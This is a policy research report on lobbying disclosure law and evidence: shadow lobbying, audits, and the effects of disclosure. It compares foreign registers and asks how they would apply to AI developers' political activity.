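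The Carmen Group, a Washington firm, agreed to pay $125,000 in the largest Lobbying Disclosure Act settlement as of 2015 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Lobbying Firm Agrees to Pay $125,000 Civil Penalty For Violating Lobbying*, 2015). The firm denied that it had knowingly broken the law. *Largest Settlement Reached for Lobbying Disclosure Act Violation* (Laham and Wang, 2015) cites media reports that the firm's amended filings revealed hundreds of thousands of dollars in previously unreported fees.

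The first criminal prosecution under the act came in 2020, 25 years after Congress passed it. The lobbyist Jack Abramoff, already notorious for the corruption scandal that helped bring about the 2007 reforms, had failed to register. Prosecutors found him through an undercover FBI agent who posed as a businessperson and hired him to lobby, not through the register, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Lobbyist Jack Abramoff And CEO Rowland Marcus Andrade Charged With Fraud* (2020). Abramoff pleaded guilty to the lobbying charge and to another over a fraudulent cryptocurrency. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggested in *The First Criminal Conviction Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act* (2020) that his history may have influenced the decision to charge him, and that the lobbying count may have been a creative way to build a plea deal. The case is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary non-filer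 risks prosecution.

### People who never register

"Shadow lobbying" is paid work to influence policy by people who do not register as lobbyists. Much of it is legal, because people who fall below the 20 per cent test need not register. This exemption is called the "Daschle loophole" after Tom Daschle, the former Democratic leader in the Senate. He joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser after leaving Congress but did not register until 2016. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005.

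In *How much lobbying is there in Washington?*, LaPira (2013) tried to measure how common such work is. LaPira and Herschel Thomas drew a random sample from Lobbyists.info, a commercial lobbying directory, and student assistants searched online for each person's current job and career in government. They found that 52.3 per cent of the people paid to influence policy had not reported any lobbying in 2012, with a margin of error of 5.1 points.

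This does not mean that half of Washington's lobbyists break the law. The researchers counted anyone in the private sector whose job was to influence public policy, whether or not they met the legal definition of a lobbyist, and had no data on how those people spent their time. The estimate also depends on whom the directory listed. It would be too high if the directory included many communications staff or policy analysts, and too low if it missed discreet advisers.

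LaPira also estimated that organisations spent $6.7 billion on influencing the federal government in 2012, about double the reported total. This figure is much less reliable. LaPira assumed that an unregistered person accounts for as much spending as a registered one, about $270,000 a year, but someone who lobbies for 10 per cent of their time would presumably account for less. The estimate could also count some money twice, because a registered company's total should already include the cost of lobbying by its unregistered staff.

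The study also found that former congressional staff were much more likely to register as lobbyists than former agency staff. LaPira infers that people tend to see work on a bill as lobbying, but not work on a regulation. Some of the difference is probably legal, since most career officials at agencies are not covered officials. If Congress passes an AI law and leaves the details to an agency, much of the effort to shape those details may come from people who have never appeared on a lobbying form.

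d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked for unregistered lobbying indirectly, through its effect on revenue. They identified former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined firms with large lobbying practices but did not register. They then compared each firm's reported lobbying revenue before and after these people arrived. Revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent, and the rise coincided with the new arrivals. Unregistered recruits who had never worked in Congress had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the firms were simply growing or that extra staff had freed up the registered lobbyists' time.

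The increase was about as large as the effect of a typical registered lobbyist. If the new arrivals really spent less than a fifth of their time on lobbying, they must have been exceptionally productive. The economists think it is at least possible that failure to follow the 20 per cent test is widespread, because people apply the test to themselves and nobody monitors it. The explanation could also be innocent. A famous former senator may attract clients to a firm while registered colleagues do the lobbying, in which case the firm's filings already show the money.

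d'Este and colleagues put the value of this unregistered work at $149 million, or about 1.8 per cent of large lobbying firms' revenue over the period they studied. This is far less than LaPira's estimate because they counted only one type of person at one type of firm. They regard it as a lower bound, since they had no data on companies' own lobbying departments, think tanks or political consultancies. AI developers use all three, so neither study provides a rate of shadow lobbying that could be applied to them.

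### Did the 2007 law drive lobbyists away?

The number of registered lobbyists fell from a peak of 14,829 in 2007 to 11,504 in 2015, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016). Reported spending fell much less, from $3.5 billion in 2009 to $3.21 billion in 2015. The number of lobbyists peaked in the year the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act passed, and critics argue that the act made lobbying less transparent.

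The argument is that registering as a lobbyist came to have more disadvantages for the individual. The 2007 act required more disclosure and restricted lobbying by people who had recently left Congress. In 2009 President Obama limited the jobs that recent lobbyists could take in his administration. Someone who hoped to return to government then had a good reason to become a "strategic adviser" instead. Roll Call's *The State of K Street* (2012) reported that the rules had created the "unlobbyist", who shapes a client's strategy but does not appear in the public record.

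The best direct evidence is a finding by the Center for Responsive Politics (now OpenSecrets), described in *Happy Lobbying Reports Day! Here's What You Won't Find Out*, that more than 46 per cent of the lobbyists who stopped reporting in 2012 still worked for the same employers. Some may have kept lobbying as before without registering. Others may have cut their lobbying to below 20 per cent of their time, or may never have needed to register and stopped once the paperwork became more burdensome.

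Less demand for lobbying could also explain part of the fall. The number of lobbyists dropped by 325 in the second quarter of 2016 to the lowest level OpenSecrets had recorded, and spending was also falling, according to Truthout's *Number of Registered Lobbyists Plunges as Spending Declines Yet Again* (2016). Both have since recovered. OpenSecrets counted 13,699 lobbyists in 2025, and reported spending reached about $5.3 billion that year (The Hilltop, 2026). Registrations recovered with the 2007 act still in force, so the act cannot have permanently limited them.

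Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the act from the effects of Obama's rules, the recession and the legislative calendar. d'Este and colleagues think the new rules gave people a stronger reason not to register, but they left a full analysis to future work. Even so, a new duty that falls on people with a particular job carries a risk, because they can sometimes avoid it by changing the job.

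### What this means for a few large companies

A duty that applies to frontier developers would be much harder to avoid in this way. Officials could list the companies that meet the threshold for computing power or revenue and check the day after the deadline whether each had filed, rather than guess who spends 20 per cent of their time on lobbying. These companies would be easy to find, unlike the former lobbyists who account for many of the pending referrals. A developer could still dispute whether it met the threshold, or move its political work into an affiliate, but only a few companies could try this.

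Checking that the reports were complete would be far harder. Suppose a chief executive discusses a draft bill with a senator at a private dinner and the company leaves the conversation out of its report. Its invoices and travel records might show nothing unusual, and an auditor who asks only for documents to support the entries on the form would have no reason to ask about the dinner. The current audit could confirm the departments that Anthropic listed in 2026, but it isn't designed to find out why the Pentagon was missing.

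Public records allow some checks, such as whether a company's reported total is at least as large as the fees its outside lobbying firms report for the same work. Anthropic passes this test, since the spending it reported up to the third quarter of 2025 came to about three times the fees that Legis1 lists for its outside firms. But the test would not detect unreported staff time. Auditors found the missing political gifts because the recipients had reported them separately, but they have no equivalent record of meetings.

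The current random sample is also poorly suited to auditing this group. Each quarterly report has about a one in 700 chance of selection, so a company that files four a year could expect an audit roughly once every 177 years. The latest sample included Intel and C3.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses, but no report by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. If ten developers had to file every quarter, auditors could examine all 40 reports each year, which is fewer than half the number they examine now.

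Auditors would need stronger powers to make audits of AI developers worthwhile. In the latest review, GAO dropped one report from the sample because the lobbyist was "unable to participate", and replaced it with another. That is a reasonable way to estimate an average across 71,497 reports, but an audit could not replace a missing developer with another. The developers would also have to keep records of staff time and contacts with officials.

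## Does public disclosure change how companies or officials behave?

An accurate lobbying report has an effect only if someone reads it and then does something that a company or an official cares about, such as publishing an article, refusing a meeting or voting for someone else. Some disclosure laws in other fields have clearly worked this way. For lobbying registers, there is fair evidence that some people read them, but much weaker evidence that anyone behaves differently as a result.

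### From publication to a change in behaviour

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual account, a cycle in which a law makes companies publish new facts, readers take them in and change what they do, and the companies notice and respond. The law is effective only if the response serves its purpose. A nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease changes behavior without being effective if it leads shoppers to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat.

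Most people don't go looking for information. Fung and colleagues argue that people use it if it helps them get something they already want, is available when they decide, and is easy to understand. Companies are similarly selective about which reactions they notice.

Of eight American disclosure systems, Fung and colleagues rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. One success was Los Angeles County's requirement that restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Customers spent more at restaurants with high grades, kitchens became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. One failure was a federal law requiring 60 days' notice of large layoffs and plant closures. Workers could understand the notice, but it did little to help them find other jobs.

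Mortgage reporting is probably the best comparison for lobbying, because its main readers were organised groups and regulators. Since 1975 banks have had to publish data on their home loans, which now show the borrower's race, sex and income and the property's neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiated with them. Bank regulators also considered the data when deciding whether to approve mergers, so a poor record could put a merger at risk. Minority groups' access to mortgages improved in the 1990s, although it is hard to separate the effect of publication from that of the merger rule. By contrast, agencies do not normally consider a company's lobbying reports when making decisions about it.

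Pollution reporting had more mixed results. From 1986, manufacturers had to disclose how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released. Some promised large cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, which suggests that disclosure can change behaviour before any data is published. But some of the later reductions came only from new ways of estimating releases. Journalists also treated pounds as a measure of danger and published lists of the "worst polluters", which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the risk. Readers could make a similar mistake with lobbying totals, since Meta's, for example, covers much besides AI.

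Three of the same researchers, Fung, Graham and Weil, were less hopeful about disclosure in general in a later book, *Full Disclosure* (2007). They examined 18 policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who are supposed to use it.

Quarterly lobbying reports are hard for most readers to use when making decisions. If a company lobbies a senator on 1 July, its report is not due until 20 October, 111 days later, and the form does not name the senator. Even voters who learned of the lobbying would have trouble showing the senator clearly what they thought of it. Fung and colleagues argue that candidates may likewise have no way to tell that voters dislike the sources of their campaign money.

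### Who reads lobbying registers

*How do policy-makers engage with lobbying registers* (Fitzpatrick and Coen, 2025) surveyed elected and unelected officials in Ireland and France, which both have searchable national registers. About 66 per cent of the unelected officials and 57 per cent of the elected ones said they had consulted their country's register. Of those who had, 61 per cent did so only once or twice a year, and only two people looked every week. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents had not used the register to find out about lobbyists or lobbying.

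These figures probably overstate how many officials consult the register. Only 417 people replied, a response rate of 12.4 per cent in Ireland and 6.1 per cent in France, and officials who know the register are more likely to answer questions about it. If none of the non-respondents had ever opened it, the true share would be under 5 per cent. The survey also relied on officials' own accounts of what they did. But an official might need the register only when an unfamiliar group asks for a meeting, so occasional use could still help.

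*To inform, strategise, collaborate, or compete* (2020), a survey of more than 300 Irish interest groups, found that lobbyists also read the lobbying register. A small, well-defined set of groups did so routinely when planning their own advocacy, and a group's type and resources helped to explain whether it did.

Academics use the American filings in bulk. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), a study of when companies take public positions, matched 836 companies to the Senate's database and found that 78 per cent had filed at least one lobbying report between 2008 and 2025. The study assumes that the other 185 spent no more than the registration thresholds. That may not be true, because a company can spend more and still file nothing if nobody working for it meets the 20 per cent test. Ordinary readers are likely to misread a missing report in the same way.

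A few readers may be enough if they pass on what they find. In the mortgage case, a modest number of advocacy groups read the disclosures for everyone else. The campaign group Transparency International EU has built a search tool, updated daily, on the European Union's register of more than 17,000 organisations, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026).

### What happens when lobbying laws get stricter

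The American states can be usefully compared because their lobbying laws vary so much. Flavin (2015), in *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States*, asked whether states with stricter laws give rich and poor citizens a more equal say. As described in a summary for a London School of Economics blog (2014), Flavin used national surveys from 2000, 2004 and 2008 to place people's political views on the same scale as their state's policies, and measured the distance between them. Across the country, policy was closer to the views of people with higher incomes. Flavin then ranked the states by how strong this pattern was and compared the ranking with an index of how strictly each state regulates lobbyists.

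States with stricter lobbying laws had more equal representation. The difference was larger than those associated with competitive elections or with having fewer for-profit interest groups, which political scientists often use to explain equality. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of lobbying laws, but it is only an association. States with a more egalitarian political culture may both represent poorer citizens better and pass stricter laws. The index used to measure strictness also combines disclosure rules with bans on certain activities, so gift bans could account for the whole result.

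*How Does Lobbying Regulation Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most* (Blau, Stewart and Whitby, 2018) examines investors' reactions to the 2007 federal reforms. If investors expected the new law to make lobbying less useful, shares in companies that lobbied should have fallen when President Bush signed it. Those shares did underperform the market, by 0.7 per cent over three days and 1.4 per cent over 21 days. But after controlling for other characteristics of the shares, the economists found that companies that lobbied did no worse than companies that didn't. Among companies that lobbied, those that spent the most relative to their assets fell furthest.

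The initial drop is suspiciously large. The average company in the sample was worth about $12 billion and spent about $2.8 million a year on lobbying, so a fall of 0.7 per cent is $84 million, or 30 years of lobbying at that rate. The signing also came during the credit crisis of 2007, and investors had some warning because both houses of Congress had already passed versions of the bill. The result for the heaviest lobbyists is more interesting, but investors may have been reacting to other parts of the 2007 act, which also restricted gifts, lengthened the period before some former officials could lobby and raised penalties. The study does not measure whether companies lobbied differently afterwards.

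### Could disclosure make things worse?

Publicity could lead companies to avoid the lobbying register. In a preliminary draft, *Corporate Shadow Lobbying*, Nagaraj (2026) studied companies affected by three tax audit campaigns that the IRS launched in 2019. Nagaraj used location data from 179 million smartphones to follow devices linked to lobbyists from company headquarters to the IRS and the Capitol. Up to 40 per cent of the companies that sent lobbyists to the IRS disclosed no lobbying.

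Nagaraj then used a think tank's list of 55 large corporations that had paid no tax. Companies on the list were more likely to lobby without reporting it than similar low-tax companies not on the list. This suggests that a company with a reputation to protect may prefer channels the public can't see. But the publicity was about the companies' taxes, not their lobbying, and a phone's location in a building does not show what its owner discussed there. Most IRS staff are not covered officials, so many of these visits probably did not have to be reported.

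The Cato Institute's *Spillovers Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* similarly suggests that companies respond to limits on political donations by moving to channels without limits. A disclosure rule should create less pressure to move, though, because it only makes a company's donations public and doesn't stop it from giving more.

If companies do avoid registering, lawmakers can broaden the rules. In *The Semisovereign Lobbyists*, Strickland (2014) found that broader definitions of lobbying in state laws from 1990 to 2012 led more groups to register. This is useful evidence for a developer report, which would apply an unusually broad rule to a small number of companies. But the study does not show that the newly registered groups lobbied any differently.

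Disclosure might also lead rivals to spend more. The lobbying data company Legis1 advertises a service that shows when a competitor has become more active on a customer's issue, in time for the customer to respond before a hearing. An AI developer that saw a rival double its lobbying might well hire more lobbyists itself. A sales page is not evidence that companies respond this way, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Groups that oppose the companies can read the same filings, but they have less money to respond with.

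Vague filings are a more practical problem. Cunningham (2025) found that almost 90 per cent of tax lobbying reports complied with the disclosure law in 2008, but fewer than half did by 2017, before compliance recovered to about 60 per cent by 2019. Larger companies complied less well, which is discouraging for a proposal aimed at large companies. Companies' own lobbyists did better than hired ones. Filers had little reason to improve if poor compliance had no consequences for them.

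Some critics also think legislators pass disclosure laws to avoid passing anything stronger. The history of state lobbying laws in *Incremental Lobby Reform* partly supports them. State legislators preferred disclosure to other reforms because it had little effect on their relationships with lobbyists, and the first laws hardly restricted those relationships. Later events led states to add real limits. The history alone doesn't establish whether the first laws delayed those limits or made them easier to pass. It does suggest that legislators rarely repeal such laws, so even a weak disclosure law could last.

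### Three gaps in AI disclosure rules

Lawmakers have already tried disclosure rules for AI developers, but those rules cover training data rather than political activity. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways they fall short. The paper relies mainly on a comparison of legal texts and on experience with food labels, so these shortcomings are predictions rather than measured effects. Its argument is still a good test for any new reporting duty.

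Some disclosure rules don't require the information needed to serve their stated purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers say whether their training data contain copyrighted material, but it doesn't give authors a way to search the data for a particular book. The LD-2 has the same defect if its purpose is to reveal what companies want from government, because it leaves out filers' positions. It is better suited to showing who employs lobbyists. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose one clear objective for each disclosure rule. A developer report that tried to expose spending, meetings and policy positions all at once could easily do each of them badly.

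When the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of food labels in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Enforcement of AB 2013 is weaker still, because no agency is assigned to it and the likely penalty, under a separate California law, is at most $2,500 per violation. Since an honest disclosure could help a copyright owner to sue, a developer might rationally prefer the fine. The federal lobbying law names an enforcer and sets far larger fines, but the incentive is similar, because a company that had privately opposed a popular safety bill might fear the publicity more than the fine.

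Companies can obey a disclosure rule without revealing much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, some manufacturers began listing it in more products because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. An AI developer could likewise list every AI bill in Congress, making it hard to tell which ones it cared about.

Shen and colleagues add that disclosure puts little pressure on companies when customers have no better alternative. If all the leading developers lobby hard, a customer who objects can't switch to one that doesn't. A register therefore depends more on officials, journalists and campaigners than on customers to put pressure on developers. This fits Shen and colleagues' advice to write disclosures for people who can analyse them, in a standard format and on a single website for all filers. The lobbying register already has a standard format and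 a single website, although its free-text descriptions of issues are hard to compare.

### What people have done with AI developers' filings

Axios and Bloomberg Government regularly report the totals from AI developers' lobbying filings. Campaign groups such as Public Citizen and Issue One use them to argue that the industry has too much influence.

There seems to be no public example of a member of Congress changing a vote, an amendment or a hearing because of an AI developer's lobbying report, or of a developer changing its position after press coverage of one. Some uses of the reports would leave no trace, such as a Senate aide looking up a company's lobbyists before a meeting. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported spending has kept rising despite the coverage. They might have spent more without it, but the disclosure requirement was never meant to reduce spending.

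Election filings have produced a more concrete response. Federal committees have to name the recipients of their larger payments, which allowed Campaign Legal Center, an outside group, to spot a pattern in Leading the Future's payments and file a complaint with a regulator that has the power to act. Anthropic's and OpenAI's LD-2 reports contain no list of payments.

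## What do other disclosure schemes ask of companies that lobby for themselves?

OpenAI and Meta already disclose lobbying information in Ireland and Germany that they do not disclose to the US federal government. AI developers have been stepping up their efforts to win over officials in both Europe and the United States, as Rojas reported in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). Some governments publish the names of the officials a company lobbied, some publish its arguments and some publish its costs, but no single scheme does all three well.

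### Whose lobbying counts: Britain and Canada

Britain's statutory register, created in 2014, covers only consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. Every quarter they give the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists their clients' names, but not what they charged or discussed. A company that sends its own staff does not register, so a meeting between OpenAI's head of policy and a minister would not appear there. Departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject, so the meeting may still become public. But the company has no duty to report it, and the lists leave out meetings with most officials.

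Only about a third of the lobbying money that Anthropic reported in the United States up to the third quarter of 2025 went to outside firms. Under the British rule, the public would have learned which firms those were but nothing about the rest of the money, most of which presumably paid for the company's own staff.

Canada covers companies' own employees and adds their lobbying time together. A company must register if its employees' lobbying, done by one person, would be a significant part of that person's job. Since January 2026 the Commissioner of Lobbying has set that level at eight hours in four weeks, down from 32. The chief executive in the earlier example lobbied for 60 hours in a quarter, far below the American 20 per cent test. That averages about 18 hours every four weeks, enough on its own to take the company over the Canadian threshold. The company's most senior paid employee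 is responsible for the filing, so the company can less easily leave it to its Washington or Ottawa office.

Registered companies must then file monthly reports of each oral communication they arranged in advance with a minister, a member of Parliament, a senior official or certain political staff, giving the date, the official's name and the subject. The report is due by the 15th of the following month, so a meeting on 1 July would be public by mid-August instead of 20 October under quarterly reporting. The monthly reports do not have to cover emails or chance encounters, and companies do not disclose what they spent. A Canadian filing can therefore show that a developer met a particular deputy minister six times in a month, but not the size of its lobbying operation.

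### Named officials in Ireland

Ireland's lobbying law covers companies with more than ten employees that lobby ministers, members of parliament, special advisers or the most senior civil servants. They file a separate return for each subject three times a year. A return lists the officials lobbied, the kind of contact, roughly how many contacts there were, and the result the company wanted, but includes no spending figures.

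OpenAI files through its Irish company. One of its returns, Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*, lists one virtual meeting and two to five in-person meetings. OpenAI explains that these included a visit to its San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and an event for small businesses in Dublin that a junior minister, Niamh Smyth, attended. An American company that hosted a cabinet secretary would not have to mention the visit on an LD-2.

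The level of detail varies between returns. In another return on Lobbying.ie, OpenAI reports two to five virtual meetings, held on 13 January and 18 March. A third return describes a one-hour meeting in person at the annual conference of IDA, the Irish agency that attracts foreign investment. The first return gives no dates. Requiring a date for every meeting would remove this difference.

Adding up the meetings across returns can overstate the total, because the same meeting can appear in several returns if the company discussed several subjects. Three returns that each report "2-5" meetings could describe as few as two meetings or as many as fifteen. Lobbyists also list officials by subject rather than by meeting, so a reader cannot always tell who attended which meeting.

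Some filers go further and let readers see their arguments. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland's return (Lobbying.ie, *American Chamber of Commerce Ireland*) links to its submission on Ireland's 2026 AI bill.

Irish government records provide a partial check on companies' lobbying reports. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) used documents released under freedom of information law to show that OpenAI's representatives met Department of Enterprise officials at a dinner in Galway in September 2024 and at a formal meeting in early October. OpenAI wanted to make the case for its technology and learn how Ireland would enforce the EU's AI Act. If the officials were below the most senior grades, OpenAI had no duty to report either meeting. Such documents can provide a second record of a private dinner, which American auditors of lobbying reports do not have.

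### Spending and position papers in Germany

The German register is the closest match to the American one because companies report their spending, and it discloses the most about what they want. Under the current rules, set out in the Bundestag's *Konsolidierte Fassung des seit dem 1. März 2024 geltenden Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)* (2024), a company must register if it lobbies regularly, plans to keep lobbying, pays someone else to lobby for it, or makes more than 30 different contacts within three months. The share of working time spent on lobbying doesn't matter, so a company whose chief executive regularly lobbies ministers must register.

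The German law covers contact with members of the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and their staff, and with the federal government down to heads of unit in ministries. This includes many career officials whose American counterparts the LDA leaves out. But the law also has a wide exception for anyone who answers a direct request for facts, data or expertise, while the American equivalent covers only written answers. If a German ministry asks a developer to explain how its models work, the two can therefore have a long technical conversation that doesn't count as lobbying, as long as the company sticks to the request.

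Registered companies describe each law or regulation they are trying to influence. By the end of the quarter, they must also upload their main position papers, with personal names removed. They give the date they sent each paper but identify recipients only in general terms, such as a ministry or "members of the Bundestag". They report total spending once a year, in steps of €10,000, within six months of the end of the financial year, so spending on a meeting in January 2025 might not be reported until the end of June 2026.

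OpenAI's latest annual figure for lobbying costs is nine to nineteen times the previous one. Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025), its entry as of December 2025, lists €10,001 to €20,000 for 2024. Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), the entry from last August, lists €180,001 to €190,000 for 2025. Staff time rose only slightly, from the equivalent of 0.20 full-time jobs to 0.25. The newer entry mentions hired lobbyists and the older one does not, so fees to outside firms are the most likely reason for the increase.

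A German consultancy, GC Germany, listed OpenAI as a client on the AI Act from October 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025). The consultancy described its work as advising on political developments and contacting members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry staff. In its December 2025 entry, OpenAI nevertheless described its lobbying as entirely its own. The contract may have ended by then, or OpenAI may have described its arrangements wrongly. Readers can spot the apparent discrepancy because German law requires both the firm and its client to register.

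The newer entry names six people who lobby for OpenAI. The 0.25 jobs include only employees who spend at least 10 per cent of their time on lobbying. If those employees work full time, the figure can cover at most two people, and at most one of them could have spent a fifth of the year on German lobbying. If the team was about the same size in 2025, an American-style 20 per cent test would have identified at most one of its roughly six members.

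OpenAI says it wants a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany and supports the creation of a German AI safety institute, to which it offers its experience from other countries. It has not uploaded a position paper on either aim. It may have made its case in conversation, which the duty to upload does not cover, or it may have written nothing that it considers a main position paper. Without one, its statement about the AI Act is almost as vague as its American reports, because hardly anyone in Berlin would say they opposed a "competitive" implementation.

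Meta's entry, Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), is much more informative. The German subsidiary lobbies for the whole group and reported spending €1,450,001 to €1,460,000 in 2025, about eight times OpenAI's figure. The entry lists 13 legislative aims. Meta wants the AI Act's implementation paused, the act made more consistent with EU copyright and online platform law, and a longer period before enforcement. It also wants Germany to apply the act without adding its own requirements, and to make the Federal Network Agency the regulator.

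Meta uploaded three two-page papers on the first of these aims. It sent one to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of the Bundestag four days later and to the economy ministry on 13 June. The other two went to the digital ministry in February and March 2026. The papers' reference numbers appear to contain their upload dates. If so, the February paper became public on 31 March, the last day allowed. That would be eight weeks after the ministry received it, which may be too late for an opponent to reply before officials make up their minds. It is still sooner than an LD-2 would disclose a meeting held early in a quarter.

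The spending figure is less useful because the entry doesn't break it down. Meta reported the equivalent of only 1.55 full-time staff and no hired lobbyists, so salaries can hardly account for €1.45 million. Events and dues to its 11 associations, which include business groups linked to three political parties, probably make up much of the rest. Because Meta uses only its own staff, a register like Britain's would not have covered its German lobbying.

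The German penalties are fairly small. The Bundestag's director can fine a company up to €50,000 for a deliberate violation and €20,000 for a careless one. But register staff can demand evidence if an entry is obviously wrong or someone gives them a concrete reason to doubt it, which the Clerk and the Secretary in Washington have no general power to do. A senior manager must confirm that the entry is accurate. If a company ignores reminders to update its entry, the register marks it as out of date. After that, Bundestag committees should not invite the company to public hearings, and ministries should not consult it on draft laws. For a company as rich as Meta, losing that access would probably matter far more than the fine.

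Campaigners want the law to go further, and their register entries show their demands, as Meta's does. In its entry, LobbyControl praises the 2024 reform but wants the rules to cover contact with officials below head of unit (Lobbyregister, 2026). Another group, abgeordnetenwatch, asks in its entry for the names of people who take part in meetings and for much higher fines (Lobbyregister, 2026). Since June 2024, the government has also had to disclose "significant" lobbying influence on its own draft laws, a rule that abgeordnetenwatch calls inadequate in theory and practice in *Reform der jetzigen Regelungen zum Lobby-Fußabdruck per Gesetz (legislativ und exekutiv)* (Lobbyregister, 2026). The rule is still an interesting alternative because it puts the duty on the ministry that knows whose arguments changed the draft.

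### Cost bands in Brussels and Vienna

The EU's Transparency Register covers companies' own lobbying as well as hired lobbyists. Companies have an incentive to register because commissioners and senior Commission officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists. The register carries no fines or criminal penalties, but a company removed from it loses that access. Companies update their entries once a year, listing the EU laws and policies they follow and giving their annual costs in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999, that get wider as spending rises. The Commission publishes its senior staff's meetings, so readers can compare them with companies' entries.

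Wide bands are easy to fill in honestly, but they hide changes. OpenAI's German lobbying costs could fall by €80,000 from 2025 to 2026 and stay in the same band. Austrian law requires even less detail. Companies with their own lobbyists report only whether they spent more than €100,000 in the year, and have nine months to do so, according to the legal database JUSLINE. Based on their German figures, OpenAI and Meta would give the same answer there, although Meta spent about eight times as much.

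Austria can impose fines of up to €20,000 for lobbying without registration, or €60,000 for repeat violations, according to JUSLINE's *§ 13 LobbyG Verwaltungsstrafen*. Enforcement may be easier when companies give only a yes-or-no answer instead of an amount, but the public learns very little from that answer.

### Duties that come with size or ownership

Other rules apply to companies because of their size, regardless of who does their lobbying. The EU's sustainability reporting standards, which the Commission adopted in 2023, include a disclosure on political influence, G1-5. Companies that consider the subject material must disclose who on the board or in senior management oversees it, their total political contributions by country and type of recipient, the main topics they lobby on, and their main positions. They must also give their Transparency Register number and identify board members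 and senior managers who held a comparable public post in the previous two years. The disclosures appear in the annual management report, which auditors check.

G1-5 is the nearest existing model for a duty on the developer itself, and it covers positions and political contributions, which the LD-2 leaves out. But a company can decide that lobbying is not material to its business, the positions are brief summaries, and a report on 2027 will not appear until 2028. Contributions to an American super PAC would count in the total, but the company could give a single figure for the whole country.

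In early 2026 the EU cut back the duty with a simplification package, which limits sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, starting with the 2027 financial year. The package also led to a shorter version of the standards, so companies may not have to give every detail in the 2023 text. Groups based outside the EU that sell enough there will have to report later, under separate standards. Meta and Google are large enough in Europe to expect some reporting duty. A smaller developer with few European staff could train a frontier model without having to report.

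In the United States, shareholders have sought similar information through proposals at companies' annual meetings. They typically request a yearly report on the company's lobbying policy, its direct and grassroots spending, its payments to trade associations and how managers approve them. Boards usually recommend voting against these proposals, arguing that the company already publishes its federal filings and a list of its associations. Meta's list does not include the payment amounts that shareholders request in these proposals.

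Even a majority vote for a shareholder proposal is normally only advisory. Outside shareholders cannot win a majority at two of the largest developers, because shares with extra voting rights give Mark Zuckerberg more than half the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together more than half at Alphabet. Votes at Microsoft and Amazon better reflect what investors in general think. For the 2026 proxy season, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff also stopped giving their view on most company requests to exclude proposals, which left companies freer to exclude them at their own legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders who could file proposals.

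### Ratings by outside groups

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades developers on their safety practices about twice a year. The assessment covers their lobbying and, unlike the registers, focuses mainly on which side they take.

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covered seven companies' positions on the EU's AI Act, state laws such as California's SB 1047, and federal plans to override state AI laws. It reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU act, opposed SB 1047 and supported the federal override. Anthropic had sought changes to SB 1047 before giving it cautious support, and had opposed the override. The index found no public information on the positions of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI on any of these subjects. It also found none on Anthropic's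 position on the EU act, or on xAI's position on the EU act and the override.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies. It added Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, Greg Brockman's role in Leading the Future, and a statement by OpenAI's head of global affairs that the company does not directly fund super PACs. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety. For Google and Meta, the institute could cite only the opposition of a trade association that both belong to. This is weaker evidence because an association can take a position that some of its members dislike.

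A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in a category called information sharing, and the experts decided how much weight to give each one. Anthropic received a B+ for the category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. These grades don't show how the panel judged any company's lobbying. The institute was clearer in its written advice, where it told both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments.

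The evidence has gaps that a register could fill. The institute's sources on lobbying are mainly news reports, companies' statements and letters to officials, and do not include a lobbying register. Its 34-question survey of the companies covers whistleblowing, testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but not lobbying or political spending. It lists OpenAI as having no public stance on California's SB 53, but cites a letter in which the company urged Governor Newsom to align the state's rules with federal and global ones. A register that required companies to report their positions would have made OpenAI state its view of SB 53. The institute says it relies mostly on public information and cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

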